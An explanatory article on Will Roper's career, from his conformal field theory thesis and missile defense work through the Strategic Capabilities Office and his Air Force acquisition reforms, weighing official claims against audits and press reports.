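# The career of Will Roper, from physics to Air Force acquisition and Istari

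## Physics, missile defense and how the Pentagon buys weapons

Will Roper is an American physicist who worked in US defense for fifteen years, the last eight of them in charge of Pentagon offices that develop or buy weapons. He was the first director of the Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), which finds new uses for existing weapons and commercial technology. From 2018 to 2021 he ran acquisition for the US Air Force, acquisition being the Pentagon's process for developing, testing and buying weapons and other equipment. He then founded Istari, which makes engineering software. His main posts were:

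- **January 2006 to June 2010:** technical staff, MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- **June 2010 to August 2012:** acting architect of the Ballistic Missile Defense System, at the Missile Defense Agency
- **August 2010 to August 2011:** member of the Missile Defense Advisory Committee
- **August 2012 to February 2018:** director, Strategic Capabilities Office
- **February 2018 to January 2021:** Assistant Secretary of the Air Force for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics
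- **After January 2021:** founder and chief executive of Istari
- **From March 2022:** distinguished professor of the practice, Georgia Tech
- **From October 2022:** member of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the secretary of defense

The dates up to 2018 come from a biography filed with the U.S. Congress and from *Dr. Will Roper*, his official U.S. Air Force biography as of August 2019. Georgia Tech announced the two later appointments in *Will Roper Joins Nunn School as Distinguished Professor of the Practice* and *Will Roper (PHYS '01, '02) Joins Defense Innovation Board* (2022).

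### Georgia Tech and Oxford

Roper earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Georgia Tech in 2001 and a master's in 2002, both summa cum laude, according to Georgia Tech's *Air Force acquisition nominee a champion of commercial technology* (2018). He studied for the bachelor's from September 1998 to August 2001, according to the biography filed with Congress, though some accounts mistakenly give 1998 as the year he received it. (The biography also has the master's beginning in September 2002 and ending in August 2002; the start year is surely a slip for 2001.) He won a Truman Scholarship in 2001 and a Rhodes Scholarship to Oxford in 2002. That year 925 Americans applied for 32 Rhodes places, according to The Whistle (2002), Georgia Tech's staff newspaper, which listed Roper among the winners of national awards who planned to teach. He was the university's second Rhodes Scholar, after S.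 Alton Newton in 1951, according to the list in Georgia Tech's *Biochemistry Student Named a Rhodes Scholar*.

Roper began a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford in October 2002 under John Wheater, a theoretical physicist. Sources disagree about when he finished. The library record for his thesis, *Boundary states in conformal field theories of the annulus*, gives the year 2008, while secondary accounts put the oral defense in July 2009. The biography filed with Congress extends his studies to April 2010, and the Air Force also gives 2010 as the year of the degree. The dates are consistent if he completed the thesis in 2008, defended it the next summer and formally received the degree in 2010, though that sequence is an inference. By any of these dates, he was already working at Lincoln Laboratory.

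Roper's thesis is in conformal field theory, the study of quantum systems that look the same at every magnification. In two dimensions, this symmetry makes many such theories exactly solvable. If the surface on which a theory lives has an edge, physicists need a rule for what happens there, and one theory may permit many rules. *Boundary Conformal Field Theory* (Cardy, 2008) describes classifying these rules as one of the field's tasks. On an annulus, a ring with an inner and an outer edge, physicists can calculate the same quantity in two ways. They can treat time as running around the ring, so that the edges are walls confining the system at every moment, or as running from one edge to the other, so that the edges are the system's starting and finishing states. These are the "boundary states" of Roper's title. The two calculations must agree. The first counts possible states of the system,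 so its coefficients must be whole numbers, which severely restricts which boundary states can exist.

String theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, needs the same mathematics. A moving string sweeps out a surface, which has edges if the string has two loose ends instead of forming a closed loop. A lecture text also titled *Boundary Conformal Field Theory* explains that the edge rule fixes where those ends may lie, on objects physicists call D-branes. In a profile for the research center MaPhySto, Wheater described his own interest as theories with an extra symmetry that the edge can break, which makes the set of possible rules much more complicated. Cardy lists no military applications, only string theory and the behavior of materials at their boundaries and around impurities.

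### Missile defense, 2006 to 2012

In January 2006, Roper joined the Systems and Architectures Group at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Defense Department. He worked in Bedford, Massachusetts, and at the headquarters of the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops defenses against ballistic missiles. In his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for William Roper* (2018), he said his work there included radar and infrared sensors, stealth and ways of defeating it, drones, air defense, space systems and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

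In June 2010 he became the agency's acting system architect while remaining a Lincoln employee. The biography filed with Congress lists both jobs under the laboratory. He also won the agency's Contractor of the Year award, which is consistent with that arrangement. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Will Roper*, he started out as the agency's "chief futurist", but that title does not appear in the dated records. The Air Force biography places his work as a missile defense adviser to the Pentagon's acquisition chief before the architect post, but its chronology dates his advisory committee membership to 2010 and 2011, when he already held that post.

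A missile defense is a network in which satellites and radars detect and track an incoming missile, a command system relays the tracking data, and interceptors on land or at sea try to hit the missile. The architect works out which pieces the network needs and what each must do for the whole to function. If a radar sends tracking data to a ship hundreds of miles away, for instance, somebody has to establish that the data will arrive early enough and be precise enough for the ship to fire. The Department of Defense's *Statement of Work* for the agency's engineering team describes the job in terms of an "integrated and layered" architecture, definitions of the threats, and requirements for each element. "Layered" means that if one interceptor misses, another can try to hit the same missile later. Roper told the Senate committee that he also managed the agency's "black," or secret, programs.

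According to his official Air Force biography, Roper "developed 11 new systems, including the current European Defense architecture" at the agency, along with advanced drones and classified programs. The same claim appears in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *William Roper, Ph.D*. Neither biography lists the 11 systems, and outsiders cannot check the count because some of them are classified.

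The European part of the claim is easier to check, and the dates count against reading it literally. According to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, President Obama announced the new European approach in September 2009, nine months before Roper became acting architect. The announced plan already had four phases spread over a decade, beginning, as SpaceNews reported, with ships carrying SM-3 interceptors in European waters and a mobile radar in southeastern Europe. Several offices also worked on the plan. In 2011 testimony for the Department of Defense, an official described working on it with the Pentagon's policy and acquisition offices, the Missile Defense Agency and the Joint Staff.

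Roper could still have contributed a good deal. He had worked at the agency's headquarters before the announcement, and much of the design remained open after it. The agency's director, O'Reilly (2010), told a House subcommittee in December 2010 that the timing of the four phases would depend on progress in technology, product development and testing. In an accountability report on missile defense, the Department of Defense listed a proposed tracking satellite system and an improved SM-3 as being at the stage of analyzing possible solutions, well short of a finished design. It is therefore plausible that Roper "helped design the later phases," but saying he "developed the European architecture" is probably too generous. Roper himself told the Senate, more modestly than his biographies, that he had "designed new capabilities, many of which are fielded today."

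The agency was also an unusual place to learn how weapons get built. Unlike the Air Force, where Roper would later run acquisition under the Pentagon's ordinary system, it had its own development phases and tracked its mature programs against six baselines: schedule, technical content, testing, operational capacity, resources and contracts. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) compared the agency's accountability with that of other Pentagon programs and identified an opportunity to strengthen the agency's approach.

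### From requirement to production

When Roper took over Air Force acquisition in 2018, a major weapon normally went through five steps.

1. **Requirement.** A military service writes down what the weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and what it must carry. For large projects a panel of senior officers from all the services reviews the document.
2. **Early development.** Companies study designs and work on the riskiest technologies, sometimes by building competing prototypes.
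3. **Full development.** The Pentagon commits to a design and normally to one main contractor, which completes the engineering and builds test vehicles. By this point the project is a *program of record*, meaning that it has its own approved line in the military's long-term budget.
4. **Testing.** Engineers check the weapon against its specification, and military crews then try it under realistic conditions.
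5. **Production.** The factory starts with small batches, often before testing ends, and moves to full output later. Decades of maintenance follow.

Formal reviews called milestones separate the stages. At each one, a designated official decides whether the project may enter early development, full development or production.

The F-22 fighter is a fair, if extreme, example of which stages of developing a weapon take the longest. The Air Force identified the need in 1981, hired two teams to build competing prototypes in 1986, and picked Lockheed's design in 1991, after its prototype had flown. The first development aircraft flew in 1997, and the fighter entered service in December 2005. Deciding what to build took about five years, and the competition took another five. The remaining fourteen or so came after the Air Force had chosen the winner.

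Budgeting adds further delay because Pentagon planners start assembling a budget about two years before the money arrives. An idea that nobody foresaw usually has to wait or be funded with money taken from something else. That wait is one reason prototypes are abandoned. Many successful demonstrations never reach *transition*, the step at which a military service takes over a prototype and pays for it, because no service has set money aside. People in the field call this gap the "valley of death".

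In his answers to the Senate committee, Roper blamed acquisition problems mostly on decisions made early in a program. He argued that officials should reconsider requirements that drive up cost or cause delays instead of treating them as fixed. He wanted more prototypes before the Air Force committed to a program, so that bad ideas would fail while they were cheap. He thought that keeping "flawed, costly, or technologically-unsupported concepts" from becoming programs of record would cure many of the Air Force's acquisition problems. In his *Opening Statement* (2018) at the confirmation hearing, he attacked "cumbersome, paper-driven processes" and cited the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes as products of a more human approach.

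Reviews and cost estimates exist because earlier programs ran over budget or reached production before they worked, and Congress tightened the rules in 2009 for that reason. Roper told senators that the 2009 law was an important part of the reforms and promised to carry it out. Programs that build prototypes can still spend a long time in development after a design is selected, as the F-22 did. Prototyping helps at that stage only if it exposes problems that would otherwise surface in full development.

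### What the acquisition executive decides

The assistant secretary is the Air Force's *service acquisition executive*, the civilian official who oversees acquisition for one military department. Sources differ on the size of Roper's portfolio. His biography prepared for the U.S.-China commission in 2019 gives more than 465 programs and over $40 billion a year, while the Air Force's version of August 2019 gives more than 550 programs and over $60 billion. He was also acquisition executive for the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter and oversaw space programs. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Erich Hernandez-Baquero*, Congress has since created a separate assistant secretary for space acquisition and authorized that official to act as acquisition executive for space systems. Roper's job was therefore broader than the current one.

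Roper told the Senate that the acquisition executive enforces the acquisition rules, leads the workforce, manages the Air Force's science and technology program and makes the milestone decisions on programs delegated to the post. In practice, the executive can let a project enter development or hold it back, approve a contracting strategy, and delegate decisions to program managers. Congress had just enlarged these powers through laws passed in 2015 and 2016, which returned authority over programs from the secretary of defense's staff to the services and created faster routes for prototyping and fielding.

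People outside the acquisition executive's office make many of the decisions that determine whether a weapon succeeds. The executive can argue about a requirement, but the Air Force's chief of staff and the joint panel control it. He cannot create a budget line, because the Air Force's leaders propose one, the secretary of defense and the White House approve it, and Congress votes the money. When Congress fails to pass a budget on time, stopgap funding generally bars new programs from starting. Roper told the committee that, in his experience, such instability had taken control away from the military. A losing bidder can also contest an award before the Government Accountability Office, which often halts work until the auditors decide. Roper backed calls to reform that procedure. An independent testing office, which reports to the secretary of defense and Congress, judges for itself whether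 a major weapon works in combat conditions.

The committee asked Roper whether he understood that he would be "the one accountable for both successes and failures" of the Air Force's major programs, and he answered yes.

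## The Strategic Capabilities Office, 2012–2018: new uses for existing weapons

Ash Carter created the Strategic Capabilities Office in August 2012, while he was deputy secretary of defense, and put Roper in charge of it. The two had met when Carter was an under secretary and Roper, then at the Missile Defense Agency, gave a briefing that Carter later called "spectacularly smart". Carter brought him to the Pentagon and, according to Breaking Defense, told reporters that he had built the office around him.

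Carter had pushed the Pentagon to field bomb-resistant vehicles quickly during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he wanted the same speed for longer-term problems, above all China, which he thought was getting too little attention. Programs that would deliver in ten or fifteen years were too slow for him. A second reason, according to Roper, was that the Pentagon had let many of the capabilities it would need against a major power go dormant after the Soviet Union fell (Pellerin, 2016, *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office Gives Deployed Military Systems New Tricks*).

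### Secrecy and money

The office had almost no public profile until February 2, 2016, when Carter, by then secretary of defense, introduced it in a speech to the Economic Club of Washington (Department of Defense, *Remarks Previewing the FY 2017 Defense Budget*). According to Federal News Network's *Recently declassified Pentagon weapons office*, even the office's existence had been classified. That account is almost certainly incomplete, because Breaking Defense reported that Mackenzie Eaglen, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, found traces of the office in Pentagon budget documents going back to fiscal 2013.

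Roper wanted secrecy because the projects were meant to surprise an enemy early in a war, but a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. In April 2016 he told senators that hiding every surprise would make the Pentagon favor fighting a war over preventing one, and that there was "no easy math" for deciding what to reveal (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, 2016). The projects that he and Carter described in 2016 were therefore a selection, chosen partly for their effect on China and Russia, and Roper said the best projects stayed secret.

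The office's budget was $50 million in 2012, according to Federal News Network. Eaglen found that it rose to $125 million for 2014, $175 million for 2015 and $530 million for 2016, and the Pentagon requested $902 million for 2017. It exceeded $1 billion by 2020, according to Thomas's *Kratsios Steps In After Griffin Resigns as Pentagon R&D Head* (2020). A later Department of Defense biography, *The Honorable Dr. Will Roper*, credits Roper with growing the office to $1.6 billion a year but gives no date for that figure.

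In April 2016 a small staff handled this money: six government employees, about 20 contract engineers, and 13 military personnel and others on loan. Roper said in July that the office spent $60 million on its own operations and the rest on projects, Federal News Network reported.

### Starting from the weapon

An ordinary acquisition program starts with a requirement and ends, many years later, with a weapon. In his written testimony for the same hearing, *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, Roper (2016) described a process that "flows in reverse". His staff started with weapons the military already owned and looked for other missions they could serve. Teams at the Pacific and European commands told them which problems commanders most wanted solved. The office aimed for five or six new ideas in each budget cycle.

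The Strategic Capabilities Office then paid for a prototype, usually over two to four years, inside the program office that already managed the weapon. If the demonstration worked, the project would move to the military service. This arrangement let a small staff use the services' engineers. It also let a service see what a new capability could do, and roughly what it would cost, before committing to a program of record.

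The limits of existing hardware also gave the team a clear reason to stop if a new sensor was too big or heavy for a missile, or drew too much power. Roper was already arguing for flexible requirements in 2016. If a requirement called for a vehicle to reach 500 miles per hour, he said, an engineer should be able to offer 480 for much less money.

The testimony sorted the projects into three groups. The first gave existing weapons new uses. Pellerin reported in *DoD Strategic Capabilities Office is Near-Term Part of Third Offset* that the office was adding a seeker to the Army's ATACMS missile, which was built to hit targets on land, so that it could also hit moving ships up to 300 kilometers away. The second group made several systems work together. Stealth fighters carry few weapons, so the office proposed an "arsenal plane", a large aircraft that would stay out of danger and launch weapons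 at targets the fighters found. The third group added commercial technology, such as smartphone-class sensors that would let a bomb navigate where an enemy was jamming GPS.

In one project seeking a cheap defense against missile attacks, the office combined a Navy projectile, an Army howitzer and an Air Force fighter radar rebuilt for use on the ground. The projectile came from the Navy's work on a railgun, which launches shells with electricity.

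Roper justified the approach by comparing the United States to a football team that had run a successful playbook for too long. China and Russia had watched about 20 years of American operations in the Middle East and designed their weapons to counter what they saw. A good team in that position, he argued, keeps its players and adds trick plays, such as running from a passing formation. Using familiar ships, aircraft and missiles in unfamiliar ways would force an opponent to prepare for many more possibilities.

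Roper accepted that new tricks with existing weapons would stop working once opponents learned them. He expected major powers to copy whatever the Pentagon revealed, and he said his office was giving agencies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) time to work on longer-range technology. He also argued that experienced American crews would master new tactics faster than their rivals. That is plausible, but he gave the senators no evidence for it in his written statement, and the public examples are not enough to show whether he was right.

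### SM-6: an air-defense missile that can sink a ship

The Navy developed the Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) to protect ships from aircraft and missiles. After launch, the ship's Aegis combat system steers it using the ship's radar. Near the target, the missile's own radar seeker can take over. The office and the Navy modified the software so that the missile could also attack ships. *U.S. Navy Is Turning Anti-Aircraft and Cruise Missiles into Ship Killers* (Dillow, 2016) reports that an SM-6 sank the decommissioned frigate *Reuben James* off Hawaii in January 2016.

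Because the SM-6 gained its anti-ship capability through software, every SM-6 the Navy was already buying now counted as an anti-ship missile. The Navy had planned to buy 60 missiles with that capability over five years, and the figure rose to more than 600. A new anti-ship missile would have needed its own development program and production line.

The idea was not entirely new, though. After the destroyer USS *John Paul Jones* fired an SM-6 at a surface target in a test, the missile's manufacturer, Raytheon, said an anti-ship capability of the older SM-2 family had "successfully carried over" to it, Shephard Media's *SM-6 engages surface target* reported. CSIS's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)* gives the warhead's weight as 64 kilograms, against more than 200 for a dedicated anti-ship missile such as the Harpoon, and cites an analyst's view that a hit would more likely disable a large warship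 than sink it. The *Reuben James* was empty and could not maneuver or shoot back.

Official testing has lagged behind the announcement. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, noted in its fiscal 2019 report, *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6)*, that the Navy had added the anti-ship capability but had not yet tested it under operational conditions. By December 2021, the Navy had demonstrated more of the capability but had still not run an operational test of whether it would work against an enemy who was fighting back, according to DOT&E's *Standard Missile-6 (SM-6) Family of Missiles*. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report, *SM-6*, lists attacks on ships among the roles of the current versions and records no tests that year outside missile defense. The SM-6 is still the Strategic Capabilities Office's best public success because the upgrade reached a missile in service, but how well it would do against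 a defended warship is much less certain.

### Perdix: 103 drones and no leader

Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first designed Perdix, a small drone. In 2013 engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Roper's former employer, adapted it for military use. It weighs 290 grams, has a wingspan of about 30 centimeters and flies for more than 20 minutes, according to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*. It fits inside the dispenser from which a fighter ejects flares to distract heat-seeking missiles. It was meant to let a fighter search a dangerous area without loitering over it.

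In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornets released 103 of these drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense reported that the drones survived ejection at Mach 0.6, temperatures of minus 10°C and large shocks. They then made decisions collectively, flew in formation and adjusted when drones joined or left the group.

Each drone communicated with all the others and none led the swarm, so losing one did not leave the rest without instructions. A human operator chose what the office called a "play", such as watching a field, and the drones coordinated with one another on how to carry it out. They could not switch plays on their own, which was supposed to keep their behavior predictable.

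The test showed that cheap drones made of commercial parts could survive launch from a fighter and coordinate in large numbers. It was not a combat test, and neither the announcement nor the fact sheet mentions jamming, enemy defenses or any measure of how well the drones searched an area. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed Duke University's robotics program, thought the test mattered mostly because the Navy, which she considered hostile to drones, had agreed to do it. She told Air & Space Magazine, in *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, that communications bandwidth limited the size of a swarm in practice. That may be because the number of connections grows much faster than the number of drones. If every drone really exchanges messages with every other, 20 drones need 190 connections and 103 drones need 5,253.

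The launch conditions were also milder than some that officials had described earlier. Carter said in February 2016 that a fighter had ejected Perdix at Mach 0.9 during a 2015 exercise in Alaska, and Roper said in April that the drones had to withstand minus 40 degrees. The October announcement confirmed the current design's reliability only at the lower speed and higher temperature.

Reports of the Alaska exercise, called Northern Edge, count different things. Roper's testimony refers to 150 drones, most naturally a total for the whole exercise, while the Department of Defense's *DoD Tech Transformation Holds Surprises for U.S. Adversaries* (2016) gives 20 as the most that flew together. The fact sheet adds that Perdix flew 90 missions there, which would fit the total of 150 if some missions used several drones, but no official account explains how the figures relate. The National Interest's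 *Pentagon Mad Scientists Have Made the F-16 Even More Lethal* reports 72 launches from fighters, and the 90 missions may also have included launches from the ground. The largest swarm therefore grew from 20 drones at Northern Edge to 103 in October 2016.

When the Pentagon publicized the Perdix test in January 2017, Roper stressed that humans would "always be in the loop" in its future battle networks. Strictly, a human in the loop must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Perdix operators approved the task but left individual maneuvers to the swarm. Roper's other remarks from the period fit this looser meaning. At a conference in late 2016, he said the military would have to "let some of the reins go" to make decisions at machine speed, while keeping control of strategic effects. He favored simple AI systems that did simple tasks predictably. His promise is best read as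 a policy on important decisions, especially the use of weapons, and the Perdix test did little to show how it would work in a fast-moving fight.

### How many projects succeeded

Roper told the Senate in April 2016 that the office had produced 15 projects containing 23 capabilities. He said six would transition to the services by the end of the year and none had failed to do so. By 2017 the services had accepted all six projects that the office had offered them, and 28 more were in progress. According to Roper's later biography, which covers a larger group, "over three fourths" of the office's prototypes became military programs.

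These claims can all be true. The perfect record covered only the few projects that had reached the point of decision, and it left out any that the office had dropped. The later figure is more believable, because it would be surprising if every one of several dozen risky prototypes had worked, and Roper himself said "you want your failures to occur in prototyping". But nobody outside the Pentagon can check that figure, because the biography does not list the prototypes or say how many there were, and most were secret.

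Transition is also an easier test than the one Roper set in July 2016, when he said of his office's work, "If we don't field it, it doesn't count." A service can accept a project, put it in a budget and later cancel it. Of the five best-known public projects, the SM-6 clearly passes the stricter test. Official and press accounts from 2016 and 2017 leave the other four at earlier stages:

- **Maritime Tomahawk**, a version of the Navy's land-attack cruise missile that can hit ships, had a place in the Navy's 2017 budget request. Roper counted this as a transition.
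- **The hypervelocity projectile** had been fired from an Army howitzer by early 2016, and by 2017 production had moved from government laboratories to industry. Chris King, an executive at its maker, BAE Systems, warned in 2016 that the guns would need changes too, possibly including new propellant and automatic loading. It would also need sensors and fire control able to guide it to an incoming missile.
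- **The arsenal plane** was still a plan. The office and the Air Force intended to build and test a prototype by fiscal 2020.
- **Perdix** was looking for a home in January 2017. The office was working with the services on a transition and seeking companies that could build batches of up to 1,000.

The 2016 announcements are poor evidence of what the office delivered, and they fall well short of showing that all five are weapons in service. However, none of this shows that the four failed.

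### Attempts to close or move the office

The office lost some of its independence as Roper was leaving. It had reported directly to the secretary of defense, but a 2018 reorganization put it under Michael Griffin, the new under secretary for research and engineering. Roper had lobbied against the change because he feared the office would become slower and less inventive without direct access to the secretary, according to *House committee explores ending Strategic Capabilities Office* (Mehta, 2018).

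In April 2018, two months after Roper moved to the Air Force, a House subcommittee proposed that the Pentagon write a plan to close the office by October 2020 and transfer its powers. The aim was to spread the office's culture across the services, according to a congressional aide cited in Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers Push Pentagon on Reforms, AI, New Missiles* (2018). Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan had similarly argued that the services would have less need of a special office if they learned to build prototypes quickly themselves.

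Roper replied on April 27 that closing the office could delay several Air Force projects or force them to start again, Inside Defense reported. He was not a neutral judge, since he had founded the office, but by then he was also responsible for the Air Force programs he said would suffer. The final bill softened the proposal by requiring the secretary of defense to submit a plan by March 2019 to keep the office, close it or transfer its functions, according to Military Times' *The fate of DISA and other org chart changes* (2018).

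Griffin then tried to move the office into DARPA. Breaking Defense's *Top DoD Official Shank Resigns; SCO Moving To DARPA* (2019) reported that the office's director, Chris Shank, resigned over the plan in 2019 and that the Joint Staff and three military commands objected in writing. They argued mainly that DARPA pursues very difficult technology on open-ended schedules, while Roper's old office existed to field technology within two to five years. Roper declined to take a side this time, saying he had to "leave that mission to others". Congress settled the dispute by moving the office from Griffin to the deputy secretary of defense.

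The office moved again in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, put it under the supervision of the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), preserves the deputy secretary's legal authority over the office but otherwise restores much of the arrangement that Roper had opposed. Emil Michael, the under secretary and also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, confirmed the new structure to a House subcommittee that May (Michael, 2026, *Science and Technology Posture*). The office's assigned mission, which has changed little since 2012, is still to find disruptive uses for existing weapons and nearly ready technologies.

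## Air Force acquisition chief, 2018–2021: shorter schedules and digital design

In February 2018 Roper moved from an office of about 40 people to an acquisition workforce of more than 51,000. The official size of his portfolio rose from over $40 billion a year to over $60 billion by August 2019. Much of the increase probably came from a different way of counting, because the U.S. Air Force's *Acquisition Annual Report* for 2018 had already put the fiscal 2019 acquisition budget at $56 billion.

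Roper prioritized speed, mainly because of China. He argued that during the Cold War, the United States could develop technology nobody else had, keep it secret and surprise an enemy with it. Now that rivals could buy much of the same technology commercially, he believed the advantage would go to whoever fielded it first and replaced it soonest. He told an audience in April 2019 that an Air Force focused only on saving money would "lose, with more money in our pockets", Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) reported.

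The argument depends on how often each side upgrades. Suppose a rival's aircraft start 20 percent worse but improve by 10 percent every three years, while American aircraft improve by 10 percent every ten years. The rival takes a permanent lead after 12 years. The slower side can stay ahead if it makes much bigger improvements each time, and Roper's case was weaker on that point. His earlier argument for prototypes, that building a weapon early exposes its faults, applies even without a rival.

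### Cutting 100 years from the schedules

Section 804 of the 2016 defense authorization act lets a program skip some of the usual reviews and paperwork if it can build a prototype, or field a nearly finished system, within about five years. Buying a prototyped weapon in quantity requires a separate, later decision. Roper said that Section 804 contained almost no new authority, since the ordinary rules already let managers drop unnecessary steps, but he valued it as a signal that Congress would support people who did so. He also delegated decisions, and said in *Time is of the Essence*, an early 2019 interview in Airman Magazine, that the number of officials who could approve a program's next stage had risen from one to 100.

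In May 2018 he told each program office to track how much time it was saving compared with the traditional approach. The goal, which the Air Force called the Century Challenge, was to cut 100 years from program schedules. The total was 62 years on September 30, and in spring 2019 Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson announced that it had reached 100.5 (the U.S. Air Force's *Need for speed*).

Managers calculated the 100.5 years saved by subtracting each program's new planned schedule from its old one and adding up the differences across the portfolio. The savings averaged less than three months for each of the more than 465 programs Roper oversaw, but a few programs accounted for much of the total. Defense News reported that the replacement of the B-52 bomber's engines contributed more than three years and two hypersonic missiles contributed five years each. A six-month cut to a classified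 space program's schedule brought the total past 100 years. Estimates also changed. The annual report listed a saving of four years for a set of F-22 upgrades, and Defense News later reported two.

The method credits a larger saving to a program that started with a slower plan, and it counts the saving before anything has been built. Plans can also slip. In September 2018, eight of the Air Force's largest programs were a combined 20 years behind their original schedules, according to the annual report.

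Roper told Defense News that some programs would slip and that he would judge the effort by comparing the time actually saved with the time promised. That was the right test, but nobody could apply it in 2019. Roper was already warning that one of the showcase programs, a set of missile-warning satellites, would launch its first three satellites two years late unless Congress moved another $632 million into the program.

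### The AGM-183A: five years saved on paper

The two hypersonic missiles are good cases for Roper's test. The Air Force canceled one, the Hypersonic Conventional Strike Weapon, in early 2020 to save money, so the five years it expected to cut from the schedule were never saved. Lockheed Martin made the other, the AGM-183A Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon. A bomber releases it, a rocket accelerates it to more than five times the speed of sound, and a glider then separates and maneuvers toward the target.

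In 2019 the Air Force expected a first usable version of the AGM-183A by fiscal 2022. All three attempts to fly the booster in 2021 failed. A complete missile flew successfully in December 2022, but the next one failed in March 2023, and the Air Force moved to end the program. It later reversed that decision and, on September 29, 2026, awarded Lockheed a $694 million production contract (Harper, 2026, *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program*).

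The contract came more than seven years after the Air Force had counted the time savings. If Section 804 moved the expected date from about 2027 to 2022, most of that five-year saving has been lost. The exact loss is unknown because the Air Force is withholding the number of missiles and their delivery dates. Some of the delay came from dropping the program and then reviving it, which had little to do with Section 804.

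Roper could fairly reply that he had wanted failures to happen in prototypes, and the Air Force did find the faults before it bought missiles in quantity. Carlton Haelig, a defense analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Harper that later testing had evidently persuaded officials that the weapon was safe and effective. A second version, with a seeker for hitting moving ships, has a less certain future. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed cutting about three quarters of the $296 million the Air Force wanted for it (Trevithick 2026, *Ship-Killing ARRW Hypersonic Missile Variant Struggling To Get Full Support From Lawmakers*).

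### What auditors found about Section 804

In 2019 GAO, Congress's auditor, warned that without consistent oversight the Pentagon could not be confident that Section 804 programs would deliver quickly. Acquisition Talk's *Update on rapid acquisition and delegation* (2019), which quotes the warning, notes that the Air Force used the authority much more than the Army or Navy did, often for work already under way, such as the F-22 upgrades and B-52 engines. Moving an existing project onto a faster route may still save time, but it isn't the same as trying out a new idea cheaply.

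GAO reported that the number of Section 804 programs across the Pentagon grew from 35 in 2019 to nearly 100 in 2022. In 2023, GAO examined 15 of them and found that some did not fully follow basic product development principles, such as the principle of dropping less urgent requirements to stay on schedule. A later GAO report, quoted by DefenseScoop, found "growing evidence" that the programs "are not delivering fieldable capabilities faster". Officials had mostly used Section 804 to develop immature technology for very expensive weapons.

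Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the average time for a major program to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, according to GAO, and that Section 804 programs were still overrunning their five-year limits. These findings are evidence against Roper's belief that most weapons could safely take the shorter route, though they don't measure his own performance, because they cover all the services and many programs that began after he left. Roper had said that anything needing more than five years was probably a generation beyond what troops could have today, and GAO found programs on the fast track that needed more than five years.

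### What the computer models replace

Section 804 shortened the approval process, but a fighter still takes years to design and test. Roper tried to shorten that work through digital engineering, which means designing, testing and planning production of a system in linked computer models before building it. He made the case in *There Is No Spoon: The New Digital Acquisition Reality*, an essay he released with a keynote speech in September 2020. The title and the speech both borrowed from the film *The Matrix*.

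Engineers have drawn aircraft on computers for decades. Roper claimed that models of an aircraft's shape, performance, manufacture and upkeep could now share data and be accurate enough for work that once required building physical hardware.

- **Design.** If an engineer deepens the space for a wheel, the software shows which other parts have to change and can make some of the changes itself. It can also estimate what the new part will cost to make and how long it will last. Northrop Grumman used such models to compare dozens of complete designs for a new intercontinental missile, where it would once have had time for only a few.
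- **Testing.** A simulation predicts how the system will perform, so engineers need fewer physical prototypes and tests. For the B-52's new engines, the Air Force planned to have companies compete with virtual engines before it chose one.
- **Production.** Planners rehearse the assembly on screen. The first aircraft off a production line normally take longest because workers are still finding mistakes. Roper said this "learning curve is dead", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roper's NGAD Bombshell* (2020).

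Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary in 2021, said in 2023 that people had overhyped digital engineering, though he thought it could save about 20 percent in time and cost. That would be a large gain on a program worth billions, but not the revolution Roper described. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that the estimated cost of the missile Roper cited, now called Sentinel, had risen 81 percent since 2020. Most of the increase came from launch facilities and their conversion, and a better model of the missile would not have prevented it.

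### The T-7A trainer

Roper's main finished example of digital design was Boeing's T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet for training fighter pilots. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab took it from computer design to first flight in three years, according to Jackson's (2020) article for Boeing, *Computer screen to first flight in three years*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force acquisition executive unveils next e-Plane, publishes digital engineering guidebook* also gives 36 months for designing and building the jet, a pace the service had last seen in the 1950s. Workers joined major sections of the fuselage in minutes instead of days, without shims, the thin pieces that fill gaps between parts.

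Roper inherited this success. Boeing paid for the design to win the contract, and its aircraft was flying by 2017, before he took office. The 36 months covered only two demonstrators. When Roper cited the project as proof in September 2020, no production version had flown, and the aircraft was not due to enter service for another four years.

That month, the aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia said he would admit he was wrong about digital engineering if Boeing avoided the huge losses that normally follow such a low bid (Aboulafia (2020), in *September 2020 Letter*). Boeing had bid $9.2 billion for work that the Air Force expected to cost more than $16 billion. By mid-2026 it had lost $3.2 billion on the program, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the secret struggles of the Air Force's T-7 Red Hawk* (2026). By that test Aboulafia was right, although a fixed price that was far too low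 would have hurt Boeing whatever tools its engineers used.

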